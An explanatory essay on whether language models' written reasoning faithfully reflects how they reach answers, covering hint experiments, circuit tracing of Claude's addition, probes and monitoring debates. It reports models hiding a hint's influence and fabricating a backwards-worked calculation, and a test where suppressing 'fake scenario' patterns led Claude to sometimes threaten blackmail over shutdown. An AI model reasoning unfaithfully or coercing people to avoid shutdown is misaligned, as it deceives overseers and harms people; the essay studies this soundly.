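A pupil may describe subtracting by borrowing while actually using equal additions, and an observer can't discover this from the pupil's answers and explanation alone. With language models, researchers can get further evidence by introducing an influence on the model's answer themselves or by measuring the model's internal activity.

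### Planting a cause

Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to models' prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the correct answer to every example question was in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. When that option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed reasons for it and never mentioned its position, much like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

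*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints, much like Hase and Potts's cues, to multiple-choice questions. They then checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint when it had changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

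Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, most of them newer, and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge hints. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model acknowledged more hints than the older one.

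These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but DeepSeek-R1, which was in both experiments, also rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't show how much newer models have improved.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

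Young scored the same reasoning texts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program counted any text with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and three other language models judged the rest. The table gives the share of influenced cases that each method counted as acknowledged:

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then three judges |
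|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods disagree most about whether a model's text reveals the influence of the professor's opinion. A model may mention the opinion but argue for the same answer on other grounds, so its text contains the phrase without revealing the influence. The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 when the program looked for phrases and seventh when Claude judged.

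An observer's inferences also depend on whether they read the reasoning text or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young describes a similar gap as suppression, but the omission may not be concealment, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses the reference to the hint.

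*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's stated reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which leads the model to look more closely at option C and adopt a good argument it finds there. If the model states only that argument, its account is incomplete but true.

In other cases the stated reasoning is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote an apparent calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result to 4. As Barez and colleagues describe it, measurements of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. The hint experiments alone could not have shown whether the account was false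 or honest but incomplete.

### When models stop following hints

A hint experiment can use only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint. If the model rarely follows hints, few cases remain, and many of those switches may be unrelated to the hint. Suppose a model would switch to the suggested answer in 2% of runs for other reasons. If it switches in 30% of runs, about one switch in 15 is unrelated to the hint. If it switches in only 3%, two in three are unrelated, and stated reasoning that doesn't mention the hint in those cases is correct.

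Young had too few cases for one hint, which consisted only of moving the suggested answer to the first position. It changed the answer in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, and he left it out of his comparison of hint types.

A model that has learned to ignore suspicious remarks may still be swayed by influences that nobody planted, so Karvonen and colleagues' search for such influences in ordinary prompts usefully complements hint experiments. Results from misleading hints also may not apply to helpful ones. Young reports that in a study by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. For this reason, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares correct and incorrect hints against a no-hint baseline.

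### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can study a model's process without planting anything if they can measure enough of its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features, which are patterns of activity that a person can label, such as "ends in 6". They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

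When the model added 36 and 59, it ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using a kind of memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same two processes as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately.

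As long as carrying and the parallel method both work perfectly, they give the same answers, so Claude's explanation predicts every answer and no simulatability score could reveal the mistake. Some errors might distinguish the two methods, but others would not. If the estimate were too low by ten, the model would answer 85, and so would a pupil who forgot to carry. But a bad estimate could also produce 95 for 31 + 54, which forgetting to carry can't explain because there is nothing to carry. An observer would need many such errors, and a model that adds two-digit numbers reliably may never make them.

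The tracing shows what happened in the simplified copy, which does not match the original model exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their findings by changing activity in the original. In one test, the model had to complete a citation with the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. This requires much the same sum, because volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the table of last digits influences the answer, as the tracing suggested.

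"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. Claude's incorrect account of how it added two numbers shows that a model's explanation of its process can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Claude also gave that account after answering, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

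### What a model can put into words

If a model can misdescribe how it adds, it would be useful to know which parts of its processing it can describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for internal activity that a model is in a position to talk about. The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in activity at one stage of processing affects the final stage, where the model chooses its words:

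J = average of (change in final activity / change in activity at this stage)

J is an average over the current word and all later ones, across a thousand varied passages. Multiplying the model's current activity by J, then applying the step that normally turns final activity into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A high score means the activity tends to make the model say that word at some point, though not necessarily next. Averaging over many passages separates a general tendency to mention something from how the model is using it in a particular passage.

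Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several tests of whether these word-like patterns affect the model's answers. In one, the researchers told Claude to silently think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method chooses the pattern for "rugby" by how much it makes the model more likely to say "rugby". A second test avoids this problem. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" before it answered. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. A pattern that only made the model say "ant" would not have changed the answer to 6, so the model must have used the pattern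 to work out the number of legs.

These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of its processing does not depend on them. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all ability to reason in several steps. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

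This resembles Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report the contents of short-term memory but not the quick, practised processes that fill it. A model's report that it was thinking of a spider may be reliable even if its account of how it produces grammatical Spanish is not. If the table of last digits is part of the processing that the model cannot put into words, that would explain Claude's mistaken account of addition. But the two projects studied different versions of Claude, and the lens is approximate. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

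A model's unstated reasoning can matter for predicting its behaviour. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An observer who had seen only its good behaviour in such tests might therefore wrongly predict what it would do in a situation that did not seem staged. The experiment does not prove that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, since suppressing the patterns could also have disrupted something else.

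### Predicting an answer before the model writes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict Llama 3.1 8B's final answer from its activity at the last word of a question, before the model had written any reasoning.

The probes did better than chance on all eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They were 88% accurate on a set of school science questions and much less accurate on some others. Ashok and May then kept only the predictions that were confident enough to be right about 90% of the time, which covered 37% of the questions on average. Probes also predicted whether the model would refuse a request. In a mixture of harmless and malicious requests, they made confident predictions for 83%, and over 90% of those predictions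 were correct.

A probe could predict the answer before the reasoning begins either because the reasoning is for show or because it reliably leads to that answer. Anyone can predict that a pupil who works out 20 + 30 on paper will write 50, but the pupil may still need the paper. A probe may also be partly solving the question itself, as human observers do. Its failures are consistent with this, since it tended to mispredict the model on questions the model got wrong and could not predict whether an answer would be wrong. Probes were also less accurate when the model went on to write longer texts.

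A more direct test is to edit the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" does not change the answer, presumably because the model has also memorized the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023), who introduced tests of this kind, found that the effect of such edits varied greatly between tasks. An edit may change the answer only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written.

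### Is reasoning text an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text alone doesn't explain a model's answer. For it to be a faithful explanation, they set four conditions:

- Relevance: changing a step would change the answer.
- Dependence: the answer comes from the steps, and the steps are not a justification for an answer reached in some other way.
- Completeness: the text includes every important cause.
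- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The last condition, soundness, is doubtful. A pupil who says "seven take away two is five" while working out 52 − 37 accurately describes bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful text need not be sound, since a model can reason incorrectly, but they still list soundness among conditions that are jointly necessary.

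They doubt reasoning text mainly because a model does many things at once, while a text describes one step after another. They argue that the text will at best describe one of several processes that led to the answer. Claude's account of carrying would be a partial description of this kind if carrying had been one of the processes the model used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives another reason, which is that training rewards reasoning text for leading to the right answer, whether or not it describes the model accurately.

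Many researchers assume that a model's chain of thought reflects its reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that mention chain of thought, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

One objection is that people's explanations of their own reasoning are also incomplete, so the standard is too high. Barez and colleagues reply that we can often check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas many users of a model's reasoning text don't check it against anything. They add that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain.

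Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning text, though imperfect, is useful for monitoring AI models. Barez and colleagues also recommend using it for that purpose, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Text that sometimes reveals a problem is enough for monitoring, even if it doesn't give a complete explanation.

Suppose a hint influences a third of a model's answers, and the model's reasoning text cites the hint as an influence in 70% of those cases and 2% of the others. When the text cites the hint, the probability that it influenced the answer rises from 33% to 95%. When the text doesn't cite the hint, the probability falls to 13%. If the text cited the hint in only 25% of the influenced cases, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability would fall only to 28%, so the missing citation would be weak evidence that the hint had no influence. This rate can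 also differ between models. In 2026, AI developers reported that reasoning text had become a less dependable guide to what their models do.

### Tasks that require written steps

Reasoning text should be better evidence of a model's internal computation when the model cannot do the task without writing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, so its later explanation that it had carried the 1 had no effect on the answer. A long calculation may require more steps than the model can complete internally before it has to produce a word. In that case, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to people thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

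Barez and colleagues accept that, for this reason, reasoning text may be more faithful on hard tasks, and propose that researchers identify these tasks. Showing that a model does better when it writes before answering is not enough to identify them, because writing gives the model more opportunity to compute, whatever the words mean. Pfau and colleagues, whose work they cite, trained models to write meaningless filler such as rows of dots, and the models then solved problems that they had previously failed.

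A researcher could test whether the content of a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing one intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes to match. For example, a model that multiplies 17 by 45 might write that 7 × 45 is 315 and 10 × 45 is 450, and add them to get 765. If changing the 315 to 415 makes it answer 865, the model must be using the written number, because confusion about an odd-looking text would be unlikely to produce exactly that answer.

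Even when a model has to reason in writing to reach its answer, the text may leave out causes that the model had no need to write down. For example, a model might have to write out a dose calculation, and use every number in it, without mentioning that it considered only one medicine because the user seemed to prefer it.
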